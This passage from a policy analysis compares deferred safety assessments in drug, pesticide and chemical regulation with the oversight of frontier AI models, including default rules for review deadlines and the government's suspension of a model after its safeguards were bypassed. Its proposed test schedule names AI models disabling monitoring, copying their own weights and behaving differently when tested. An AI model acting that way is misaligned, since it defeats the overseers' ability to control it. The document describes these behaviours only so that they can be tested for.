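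Cancer drugs make up most accelerated approvals. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) followed 166 approved uses of 113 cancer drugs from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 of these (61%) to regular approval, 30 (18%) had been withdrawn, and 34 (20%) were still waiting. The median time to conversion was 3.1 years, which somewhat understates how long the process takes because it excludes the 34 unresolved uses.

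The FDA also publishes figures for every kind of study it requires after approval, including safety studies and studies in children. Its *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* shows that 1,147 of 1,636 open requirements (70%) were on schedule on 30 September 2024, but more than half of those 1,147 were for studies not yet due to start. Following the studies from a single year is more informative, so the table shows what had happened by 30 September 2024 to the studies that the FDA required, or that companies voluntarily agreed to, in fiscal year 2018.

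| Status after six to seven years | Required by law (316 studies) | Agreed voluntarily (100 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | 35% | 69% |
| Company released from the duty | 20% | 13% |
| Delayed | 24% | 10% |
| Report submitted, FDA still reviewing | 6% | 6% |
| Under way or not yet due | 15% | 2% |

The FDA writes that most requirements from the earlier years were fulfilled, but its own figure is 35%. Companies fulfilled a higher share of their voluntary commitments. This doesn't mean that legal duties slow companies down, because many of the required studies are in children. Those studies often have to wait for safety results in adults, and volunteers for them are hard to recruit.

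Of the main categories, paediatric studies were the most often behind schedule in 2024, at about 41% of open requirements, compared with 25% for safety studies and 17% for confirmatory trials for accelerated approvals. *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* found that 65 of 137 studies the FDA had required for drugs approved between 2015 and 2019 had been delayed at some point.

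The FDA can also close a requirement that a company has not fulfilled. Of the 237 requirements it closed in fiscal 2024, companies had fulfilled 156. The FDA replaced another 19 with new requirements and dropped 62 because the study was no longer feasible or useful, or because the company had withdrawn the drug.

### The Ombudsman's ten pesticides

For pesticides, the authorities caused much of the delay. The campaign group Pesticide Action Network Europe (PAN Europe) complained to the European Ombudsman about ten substances, most of which the Commission had approved in 2010 or 2011. The Ombudsman's 2016 *Decision in case 12/2013/MDC on the practices of the European Commission* records the Commission's admission that it approved all ten when missing data prevented EFSA from completing relevant parts of the assessment. The Ombudsman was not convinced that the Commission reserved this procedure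 for minor points.

By October 2015 the companies had supplied all the data for the ten substances, but the authorities had finished assessing only three. They finished the rest before the Commission reported back in 2018. The Commission withdrew none of the ten approvals and left eight unchanged. Five years after approving the weedkiller haloxyfop-P, it limited use to one low-dose application every three years to protect groundwater. It was also proposing to restrict malathion to greenhouses because the new data did not show that the risk to birds was acceptable.

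The Commission presents the eight unchanged approvals as confirmation that its decisions were right, which is fair for those eight. But a procedure meant only to increase confidence in a safe decision should rarely lead to new restrictions, and this one did in two of the ten cases. In both, farmers had used the substance for years under conditions that the Commission later thought too loose.

The Ombudsman also criticised the wording of the Commission's approvals. In them, the Commission often told national authorities to "pay particular attention" to a risk, or to include safeguards "where appropriate", and she doubted whether such phrases legally required anything. Checks were weak too. She found products still authorised in Romania in March 2014, although the Commission had withdrawn approval of their active substance in April 2013.

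PAN Europe and the Commission later produced figures on whether the Commission had changed its practice. PAN Europe's *EU Commission breaches contract with EU Ombudsman on pesticide approvals* alleged that 20 of 22 decisions since February 2016 broke the rules on data gaps. The Commission counted 24 requests in 65 approvals, which shows how often it used the procedure but not whether each use was lawful.

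The European Ombudsman's *Decision in joint cases 1570/2018/JF-JN and 1973/2018/JF-JN* (2020) identified a worse problem with approvals since 2015. The Commission had approved several substances without knowing whether water treatment could turn their residues into something harmful in drinking water. Companies had to submit the data only after EFSA had issued guidance on how to produce it, so the condition had no fixed deadline. The Commission did not formally ask for that guidance until October 2019, and gave EFSA two years to write it. EFSA thought companies could have used existing research in the meantime, but the Commission replied that EFSA had rejected the data in 80 of 112 cases.

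### When the confirming study fails

A bad result does not automatically end an approval. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019, a trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval in October 2020, but the company contested the proposal, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. The 2022 law simplified the withdrawal procedure.

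Withdrawals have become more common. HHS OIG found that 13% of all accelerated approvals had been withdrawn, and half of those withdrawals had happened since January 2021. Companies often withdraw a use voluntarily, and not always because a trial failed. For the 30 withdrawn cancer uses in the study by Tibau and colleagues, the median time from approval to withdrawal was 3.8 years, and a quarter took almost eight years or longer.

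A trial can also satisfy the condition without answering the original question. Only 34 of the 102 converted cancer uses had a confirmatory trial that showed longer survival. On a standard European scale of clinical benefit, 23 of the 98 trials that researchers could rate showed low benefit. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, a study of 38 drugs approved between 2012 and 2017, found that the confirmatory trials for 23 of them used only surrogate endpoints as the main measure, so the follow-up could have the same weakness as the original evidence.

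### The case for approving first

A strict rule against unfinished assessments would have shortened some cancer patients' lives. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) studied accelerated approvals granted between 2012 and 2020. Some 178,708 Medicare patients received drugs for 90 cancer uses before the FDA had confirmed a benefit. The researchers combined survival results from the trials with the number of patients treated, and estimated a total gain of 76,164 years of life.

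Three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, accounted for 68% of the gain. Fewer than half of the patients took a drug for a use with a proven survival benefit, and 17% took one for a use that companies or the FDA later withdrew. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. These are model estimates, and the researchers had to infer from one insurer's records which disease each patient had. Even so, the defence of early approval seems sound for a few outstanding drugs and poor for many others, and nobody can be sure which group a drug belongs to when it is approved.

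Some evidence can also be gathered only once a product is in use. The FDA may approve a treatment for anthrax or a similar threat on animal evidence, because deliberately exposing people would be unethical. The company must then study patients if an emergency occurs, so the requirement may stay open indefinitely. Utah's prescribing pilots rely on a milder version of this argument. The European Commission (2018) adds that a study missing from a pesticide file was not always necessary, and that many gaps concern only some of the proposed uses. Blocking approval over every gap would delay safe products for little benefit.

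### Does blocking the next step work better?

The cancer drugs offer the clearest comparison. The median time to regular approval was 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at the time the FDA granted accelerated approval, and 5.6 years when it had not started. The difference was about as large when Tibau and colleagues included the withdrawn uses.

Part of the difference comes simply from starting the trial earlier. If a five-year trial begins two years before approval, patients use an unproven drug for three years. If it begins a year after approval, they do so for six. Companies may also start trials sooner for their most promising drugs, which would exaggerate the effect of the early start. Drugs whose trials showed longer survival reached regular approval in a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 for the others, so a long delay is a warning about the drug as well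 as the company.

Requiring a trial to be under way blocks approval only until the company has started the work, whereas ONR blocked construction until the companies had finished it. Both reactor companies eventually closed every issue, but two designs are far too few to estimate a completion rate. As the Westinghouse case shows, a block does not guarantee that a company will finish quickly, but it does protect the public from the unresolved risk in the meantime.

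Europe's pesticide rules contain both arrangements. When the Commission asks for proof that the factory version of a substance matches the tested one, it sets a short deadline. It expects the data before countries authorise products, which happens at least a year after the substance is approved, so countries can use the data in their decisions. The drinking-water studies were not tied to product authorisation in this way, and countries could authorise products while the question was still open.

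Blocking approval can also do harm, which these comparisons only partly show. If the FDA had held back every cancer drug until its confirmatory trial was complete, some of the patients who gained the 76,164 years of life would have died waiting. A full block makes most sense where finishing the assessment would take little time relative to the harm it could prevent, or where a bad result after approval would come too late to undo the harm.

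### From drugs to AI models

Completion rates for drug trials are a poor forecast for AI. Drug companies have to recruit patients and wait to see whether they survive, and the FDA gave the companies in the Medicare spending study a median of 49 months to finish their trials. An AI developer can copy a model and run thousands of tests at once. The government's additional tests of GPT-5.6 took less than two weeks. Where a test already exists, an AI developer has much less excuse for releasing a model before running it.

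The excuse is better for tests that nobody has invented, but the closest precedent for those is the drinking-water data, the most worrying part of the record. An AI regulator that accepts "when a method becomes available" as a deadline could wait for years, while developers replace their models every few months. A developer might retire a model without finishing its tests and ask for the same deferral for the next one.

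The risks also fall on different people. Accelerated approval mainly postpones proof that a drug helps, and the patients who take it are seriously ill and can discuss the uncertainty with a doctor. A test for loss of control concerns harm to people who never chose to use the model. The case for early access is therefore weaker for AI models, even very useful ones.

The incentives seen in drug and pesticide approval apply to AI much better than the percentages do. A developer already selling a model has the same reason as a drug company to put off a test that could end its sales. Vague wording also gives an AI developer as much leeway as it gave national pesticide authorities.

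### A condition for the deferred tests

In the invented case, the regulator could have attached this condition to the training authorisation when it deferred the loss-of-control tests:

1. The developer must not give anyone outside the company access to the model, apart from the regulator and evaluators it has approved, until the regulator confirms in writing that the developer has met this condition.
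2. The developer must run the tests in Schedule A on versions saved after a quarter, a half and three quarters of the planned training computation. It must run them again on the finished model, with the tools and safeguards it intends to release.
3. If a saved version exceeds a limit in Schedule B, the developer must stop training within 24 hours, and may resume only with the regulator's written consent.
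4. The developer meets this condition only if the finished model stays within every limit in Schedule B and an approved evaluator, with full access to the model, has repeated at least a fifth of the tests and obtained consistent results.
5. If the regulator finds that no reliable method exists for a test, the condition remains unmet. Silence from the regulator does not count as confirmation.
6. Before confirming, the regulator may add or replace a test if evidence published after the date of this authorisation shows that the existing tests could miss a serious loss of control. It must give its reasons in writing.

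The ban on outside access serves the same purpose as ONR's bar on construction. Testing saved versions starts the assessment before the developer has a finished product to sell, and testing the final configuration addresses the pilot plant problem. The last clause is a reopener with a stated trigger, so the developer knows in advance what could change the tests.

An English court would probably find that the condition meets the *Newbury* tests, because it concerns the risks of the model that the authorisation allows the developer to train. Limited release needs a separate approval, which the regulator could refuse even without the condition. The condition adds a fixed set of tests and limits that both sides know before the developer spends its money.

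The schedules would be the hardest part to write. Schedule A might include attempts by the model to disable monitoring, copy its own weights to another computer or behave differently when it detects a test. Schedule B would need a numerical limit for each, such as no successful attempt in 10,000 trials. By the rule of thumb used for Utah's pilots, that result would still be consistent with a true rate of about three in 10,000, and it would apply only to situations like those in the tests. A developer that accepts these terms risks finishing a model it cannot release, so it has a strong reason to pay for better test methods during training.

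## What happens if time runs out before the assessment is finished?

Under the condition drafted for the invented case, silence from the regulator does not count as confirmation. Many approval laws do the opposite and treat an application as approved if the authority misses its deadline, which is known as deemed approval. A law can instead treat the application as refused, or leave things as they are and give the authority more time.

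### Who pays when the authority is slow

Suppose developers submit three frontier models a month and the authority has enough staff to assess two. If a missed deadline means approval, one model a month reaches users without a finished assessment, and the public bears the risk. If it means refusal, one developer a month has to rejoin the queue through no fault of its own. If the authority gets more time instead, the backlog grows by one model a month, so after a year 12 models are waiting and a new applicant faces a delay of about six months.

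A law can also combine these defaults, for example by allowing 30 days, then one 30-day extension, then automatic approval. The extension can help assessors get through a busy month, but it can't make up for a permanent lack of staff. With the same three models a month, no model is released unassessed for the first three months. From the fourth month, one model in three is released unassessed, and the other two wait 60 days instead of 30.

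The default outcome when time runs out affects how the authority and the developer behave. If a missed deadline means approval, the authority has a strong reason to finish, but the developer may answer questions slowly to use up the time. If it means refusal, officials can turn down an application by letting the deadline pass, without having to defend the decision. California has a mild version of automatic refusal, since an unapproved application to deploy driverless cars expires after a year.

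### Deadlines in American AI policy

Members of Congress Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would let a developer deploy a covered model if the government failed to complete its review in time. Developers would have to give the NSA access to the model before its first release, and again before deploying it after a substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days, with one possible extension of another 30, to examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If the NSA finished in time, deployment would generally depend on the developer carrying out its recommendations.

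Under the bill, if the NSA found a dangerous capability on day 25, the developer would generally have to act on its recommendations before release. But if time ran out while the NSA was still testing an equally dangerous model, the developer could release it unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with Gottheimer's stated purpose for the reviews. In CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*, he wants the government to test new models and say "This is OK" or ask for changes before release. He has also argued that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, so they could not easily finish the NSA's work.

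The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. Gottheimer's party, the Democrats, will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A reintroduced bill could have a different default.

Executive Order 14409 specifies no consequence when its 30-day period ends. The Federal Register text counts the 30 days back from the date the developer plans to release the model to trusted partners, so the developer's timetable determines when the government runs out of time.

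### The case for release by default

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable in principle. She wants a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model. To restrict the model after that, the government would have to invoke a defined legal power and state its reasons.

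She was writing after the staggered release of GPT-5.6 and a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order. She points out that nobody had defined when the GPT-5.6 review began, what would justify extending it or what would happen when it expired. Officials who face no deadline can hold a model back without ever deciding anything, which leaves the developer with no decision to challenge.

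De Mooy would have every review end in one of five outcomes, each with written reasons tied to published standards:

- release
- release with conditions
- limited deployment
- a delay of fixed length to obtain more evidence
- restriction under an identified legal power

The list makes her proposal less permissive than it first appears. Before the deadline, an authority with unfinished tests could order a fixed-length delay if it explained what evidence was missing. This would suit cases where the developer had answered late or a surprising result needed checking, but it would be harder to justify if the authority was only short of staff. After the deadline, the government would need some other legal power to stop the release, and using that power might require proof of danger that only the unfinished tests could provide.

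### The objection from capacity

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a similar default two months before De Mooy. CAISI, the government's testing centre, would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or anything else, the developer could deploy without penalty.

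In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposal, Khan (2026) objects that such a regime "binds least when capacity is thinnest". If several powerful models arrived together, the centre would be most likely to miss its deadlines, and some of those models would be released with the least scrutiny. OpenAI's proposal would keep developers liable for severe harms, but Khan replies that liability does not undo a biological attack or a loss of control. Khan suggests funding the centre in line with its workload, or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

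The centre's capacity is limited. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. A draft House bill would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Khan expects that even with that budget, the centre would struggle to match industry pay for scarce experts and to build classified computing facilities.

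OpenAI partly anticipated this objection by proposing to make evaluations mandatory only once the centre had enough expertise and capacity. The centre's extra tests of GPT-5.6 were also quick. The objection is weaker against the American AI Security Act, which gives the work to the far larger NSA. But the NSA specialises in codes and computer networks, and the bill would also have it judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

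De Mooy is right that an authority should not be able to block a model by doing nothing. Releasing the model when time runs out would prevent that, but it is dangerous when the unfinished test concerns mass casualties. The law could instead let the authority extend the review only if it publishes its reasons before each deadline, and let the developer challenge those reasons in court. Developers would still have to wait for an underfunded authority, but they are well placed to lobby Congress for more funding for it.

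Anthropic (2026) would make developers responsible for leaving enough time for assessment. Under its *Advanced AI Framework*, developers engage outside evaluators. Under one enforcement option, a government agency could treat it as a violation if the evaluator had too little time or access for a sound evaluation. The agency could then seek fines or a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrected the problem. This removes the reward for delaying an evaluation until time runs out. The penalties would not necessarily stop the model that the evaluator had too little time to test, because the ban covers later models and Anthropic reserves restrictions on deployed models for extreme cases.

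A Senate bill, S. 2938, comes closer to making refusal the default. According to the text on congress.wiki, the bill prohibits anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without meeting its duties, and sets a fine of at least $1 million per day of violation. Those duties include giving the government detailed information about the system's training and architecture. The ban therefore penalises a developer for withholding information, rather than making it wait for a slow government.

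### Approval by silence in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses deemed approval for some tests of unfinished high-risk systems on real people. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*, the provider submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the Act treats the test and the plan as approved. If a country's law does not allow tacit approval, the provider must wait for the authority to authorise the test. Understaffed authorities could therefore let a test begin in one member state and delay the same test in another.

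The EU chose differently for AI in products such as cars, aircraft and trains. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 60a AI Act* lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests of these systems. The provider and the authority must agree on a testing plan. *Article 60a* carries over some rules from Article 60 but not the one on what happens if the authority doesn't reply, plausibly because a car test that no one has reviewed can kill someone on the first day.

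Article 60 has other safeguards that make approval by silence less dangerous. The provider must generally obtain the informed consent of the people in the test and be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. A test may last up to six months and can be extended once for six more. Under Article 76 of the *EU AI Act*, authorities can still ensure that tests comply with the Act, and they can suspend or end a test that breaks the conditions, whether they approved it expressly or by silence.

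### Chemicals and medicines in the United States

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. The EPA could extend the period by up to 90 days. If it took no action in that time, the company could start production. The law did not require a standard set of safety tests beforehand, and in 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported an EPA estimate that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. When the EPA took no action, often the review was unfinished and nobody had the safety evidence.

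In 2016, Congress changed the default by requiring the EPA to make a finding on every new chemical before production could begin. If the EPA lacked the information for a reasoned evaluation, it had to issue an order restricting the chemical enough to protect against unreasonable risk. If it missed the 90-day deadline, it had to refund the company's fee and still make the finding. GAO found in 2023 that the EPA usually missed the deadline and attributed this partly to poor workforce planning. The reform did not supply the staff to meet the deadline, but it meant that understaffing delayed chemical companies instead of exposing the public to chemicals the EPA had not finished assessing.

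Until 1962, an application to sell a drug in the United States took effect after 60 days unless the FDA acted. In September 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was inadequate and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. By the end of 1961, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962. Kelsey's persistence protected American patients, but a less stubborn reviewer might have let the 60 days run out. A law passed later that year barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA had approved it.

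A company may still begin testing a drug on people without the FDA's explicit approval. It can start 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays or stops the trial. The FDA can impose a hold if it has too little information to assess the risks, so a reviewer who runs short of time does not have to prove that the drug is dangerous. The agency can also impose a hold after the trial has started. American drug law requires the FDA's approval before the company can sell the drug to the public, but not before a small number of informed volunteers take it in a trial.

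### When the product is already on sale

If a regulator needs more time to assess a new model, the model stays off the market, but a product whose approval is up for renewal stays on sale during the delay, possibly on evidence that is years out of date.

EU pesticide approvals expire after a set period, and companies must apply for renewal. When a renewal review runs late for reasons beyond the applicant's control, the European Commission extends the existing approval. It did this repeatedly for boscalid, a fungicide whose approval was originally due to expire in 2018. In February 2025 the EU's General Court ruled on extensions for two fungicides, boscalid and dimoxystrobin, and for the weedkiller glyphosate. It held that the Commission may not extend approvals automatically and must examine in each case whether the applicant contributed to the delay.

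This removes a company's incentive to slow down its own review. It protects the public less when the authorities alone cause the delay, as they did for much of the late work on confirmatory data. The Commission can then still extend the approval, and the public remains exposed to any risk the review would have found.

### Does silence settle the unexamined points?

A point is usually treated as final because an authority has decided it. After a deemed approval, no authority has decided anything, which is a good argument for leaving the unexamined points open. But the developer still has a permission and may spend money relying on it, just as it would after an express decision. Legal systems resolve this conflict differently.

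German law favours the permission holder. Under its general statute on administrative procedure, an approval deemed granted because the authority missed a deadline is as final as an express one, and the authority needs the same grounds to revoke it. If the authority finishes its assessment later and finds that the project never met the legal requirements, it can withdraw the approval, but may have to compensate the holder for losses from justifiably relying on it.

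Under the American chemicals law of 1976, the EPA could in theory still restrict a chemical after it had missed the first deadline and production had begun. But the burden of proof then moved from the company to the agency, which had to prove that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the EPA's asbestos ban for failing this test, although the agency had spent about ten years on the rule.

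An authority that doesn't act in time can also lose its role altogether. Under the Clean Water Act, a state can attach water-quality conditions to a federal hydropower licence, but it waives that right if it fails to act on a request within a reasonable period of at most one year. California and Oregon agreed with the owner of dams on the Klamath River that the company would withdraw and resubmit the same request every year. The D.C. Circuit held in 2019 that this did not restart the time limit and that the states had waived their right to set conditions on the licence, which could last for decades.

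European environmental law comes closest to keeping the unfinished points open. In 2001 the European Court of Justice ruled against Belgium because regional laws allowed authorities to grant environmental permits by not responding to applications. Several directives, including the one on environmental impact assessment, required the authority to examine each application individually, and an authority that never answers has not done so. This fits the later ruling in *Wells*, since a developer cannot rely on an official's failure to act in place of an assessment the law requires.

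### The invented model after 30 days

Suppose the country's AI law gives the regulator 30 days to decide on limited release and treats silence as approval. If by day 30 the regulator has repeated the cyber assessment but finished only half of the loss-of-control tests and not begun the biological tests, the 100 organisations would still get the model.

The regulator could still demand the missing tests before general release. The deemed approval covers only what the developer applied for, which was access for those organisations, and it contains no finding about loss of control or biology that the regulator would have to reopen. Stopping the limited release in the meantime would be harder, because under rules like Germany's the regulator would need a ground for revocation, and running out of time would not be one.

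If the law also requires a biological assessment before any authorisation, that requirement conflicts with the deadline. The Belgian case supports putting the assessment first, but there a European directive took precedence over the regional laws. When both rules are in the same national statute, a court might treat the deadline as a deliberate exception to the assessment requirement, so the legislature should state which rule prevails.

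The condition drafted for the training authorisation bans outside access, which would give the regulator a separate safeguard. A deemed approval of limited release would not obviously cancel that ban, but the developer would argue that the statute had given it a right that no condition could take away. The drafters could avoid this dispute by specifying that the 30 days do not run while such a condition is unmet.

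Automatic approval would do the most damage at general release, the last stage. Millions of people could get the model before the tests were finished, and the regulator would have no later stage at which to require them. The law could follow the pattern of American drug regulation, letting small, reversible steps go ahead if the regulator doesn't respond by the deadline but requiring explicit approval for general release. Even limited release might not count as small and reversible, because one of the 100 organisations could misuse the model or lose control of it, and a later refusal would not undo the harm.

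## Can the assessment be reopened after release?

After general release, an authority may have no decision left to make about a product. In that case, under *Norton*, American environmental law requires no further study, however serious the new information. An authority that learns of a danger after release has to interrupt something people already use, and it needs a legal power to do so. In June 2026, the US government used a power Congress had written for exports to interrupt access to two frontier models.

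### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had already spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Nobody found a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic warned at the launch that no developer could make such safeguards perfect.

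Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reports that the NSA was among the users affected.

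On 26 June the government let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new automated filter that it says blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In effect, the order had returned the models to a pre-release stage, and the government then took them through limited and general release a second time.

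Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its own technical staff on hand during testing.
- It will tell officials quickly about significant ways around its safeguards and share the fixes so that they can test them.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
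- It will work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

The first commitment moves part of the assessment to before release, and the second sets up a routine for returning to it afterwards. Both depend on Anthropic continuing to cooperate, and neither applies to its competitors.

Anthropic is also drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate how serious such weaknesses are. It would score how much a weakness adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs and how easily others could find it. If officials adopted the scale, a high score could work like the stated grounds in a reopener clause, and developers would know in advance what might make them lose a release.

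### Was the danger serious enough?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents the government's case as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the safeguards could fail, and he considered the failure grave. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when it refused. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

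Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that nobody had shown it a harmful result. It later tested several less capable models and found that they could produce what the Amazon researchers had obtained from Fable 5. The company argued that every developer's safeguards have similar weaknesses, so applying the same standard to all of them would essentially halt new releases. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Some commentators suspected a political motive because the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic.

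Anthropic has the stronger argument on the published evidence. If people can get the same help from other models, withdrawing one model removes little risk. But the company was judging its own product, and the comparison covers only the method in the Amazon report. Officials could reasonably have worried that more weaknesses would be found after one turned up within days of the launch. They never published their evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether they had better reasons than the ones Sacks gave. The backfit rule would have required the NRC to put such reasons in writing.

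### A power written for exports

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. It calls this letter unprecedented in breadth because the letter covered all foreign nationals everywhere.

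Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China. The letter did not explain what military intelligence use the models made possible, or why a rule about those countries should apply to Canadians and Germans.

More basically, using a model may not count as an export at all. Under the export regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends questions and receives answers without seeing the model's code or weights. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. In January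 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use from abroad, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

Commerce could reply that access to a model can amount to a release, because users can distill it by asking it a huge number of questions and training a copy on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review counters that, for ordinary software, the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country excludes finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct their source code.

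Rozenshtein suggests a different basis. Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, for instance if they contained information necessary to develop software for cyberattacks. A ban on all foreign use would then be a precaution against a few dangerous answers, and Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop them. The letter named the models but did not mention individual answers. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face and thinks it fits the weights best. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would mainly have kept the company's foreign employees, perhaps including some needed to fix the model, from working on it.

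*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) takes no position on whether the order was wise, but objects that officials had to improvise with powers not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process. One answer is that a hearing can come later when the danger is urgent. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine at once. But that law defined the danger and guaranteed the owner a prompt hearing, whereas Anthropic got a letter that did not specify the government's concern.

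Anthropic would also have had trouble in court. Congress has exempted export control decisions from the statute companies usually use to challenge arbitrary agency action, so Anthropic could not have relied on even the weak protection in *Fox*. It could still have argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Another company, Legion Legaltech, made such arguments in a lawsuit on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the order.

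The best defence of the order is that the government had no better option. Just Security observes that without wider safety rules for AI, Commerce may be able to act only through private orders to single companies. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only under a statute that sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. The dispute was therefore mostly about evidence and procedure, which both Rozenshtein and Bullock want Congress to settle.

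An otherwise good statute might not include the power to stop a model. Bullock supports a revised version of the draft Great American AI Act, under which licensed auditors would regularly examine how developers control risks. He points out that the draft lets the government penalise a developer for withholding records from an auditor, but may not require the developer to act on the auditor's findings.

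### Narrowing a permit in California

California's DMV had a specific power to suspend driverless-car permits when a Cruise robotaxi injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit the woman and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for testing without a driver, with immediate effect. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had not initially shown officials the footage of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this.

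Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver, so it could have gathered new evidence and worked its way back through California's permit stages. It resumed some driving with people at the wheel in 2024, but its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

The DMV acted more narrowly against Waymo. On 11 November 2026 it barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. A week later its cars were still carrying passengers on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

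The restriction on Waymo matched the evidence, since the cars had failed on freeways. The DMV could impose it easily because a deployment permit specifies the types of road the cars may use. The Fable 5 order divided users by nationality, although an American could have exploited the weakness as easily as anyone else. Salvador's model deployment card would allow a restriction like Waymo's on a frontier model, because the regulator could withdraw one of the listed uses. Anthropic's filters already work a little like this, since an older and less capable model answers when one of them blocks a request to Fable 5.

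### The Commission's new powers over models

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If those are insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require the developer to comply with the Act, and to reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

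The Commission can also begin with a structured dialogue, in which the developer may offer to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make that offer binding and close the case. If it had handled the Fable 5 dispute this way, it could have made Anthropic's promises about safeguards legally binding. The Commission must normally give the developer at least 10 working days to respond before it acts, except in urgent cases. The developer can challenge the decision in the European courts.

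These powers partly make up for the lack of approval before release, because the Commission can later disagree with the developer's own assessment. By then, millions of people may depend on the model, and an evaluation thorough enough to justify a recall could take months. The Act gives developers much better protection against a mistaken order than Anthropic had, but the public might have to wait longer for a justified order.

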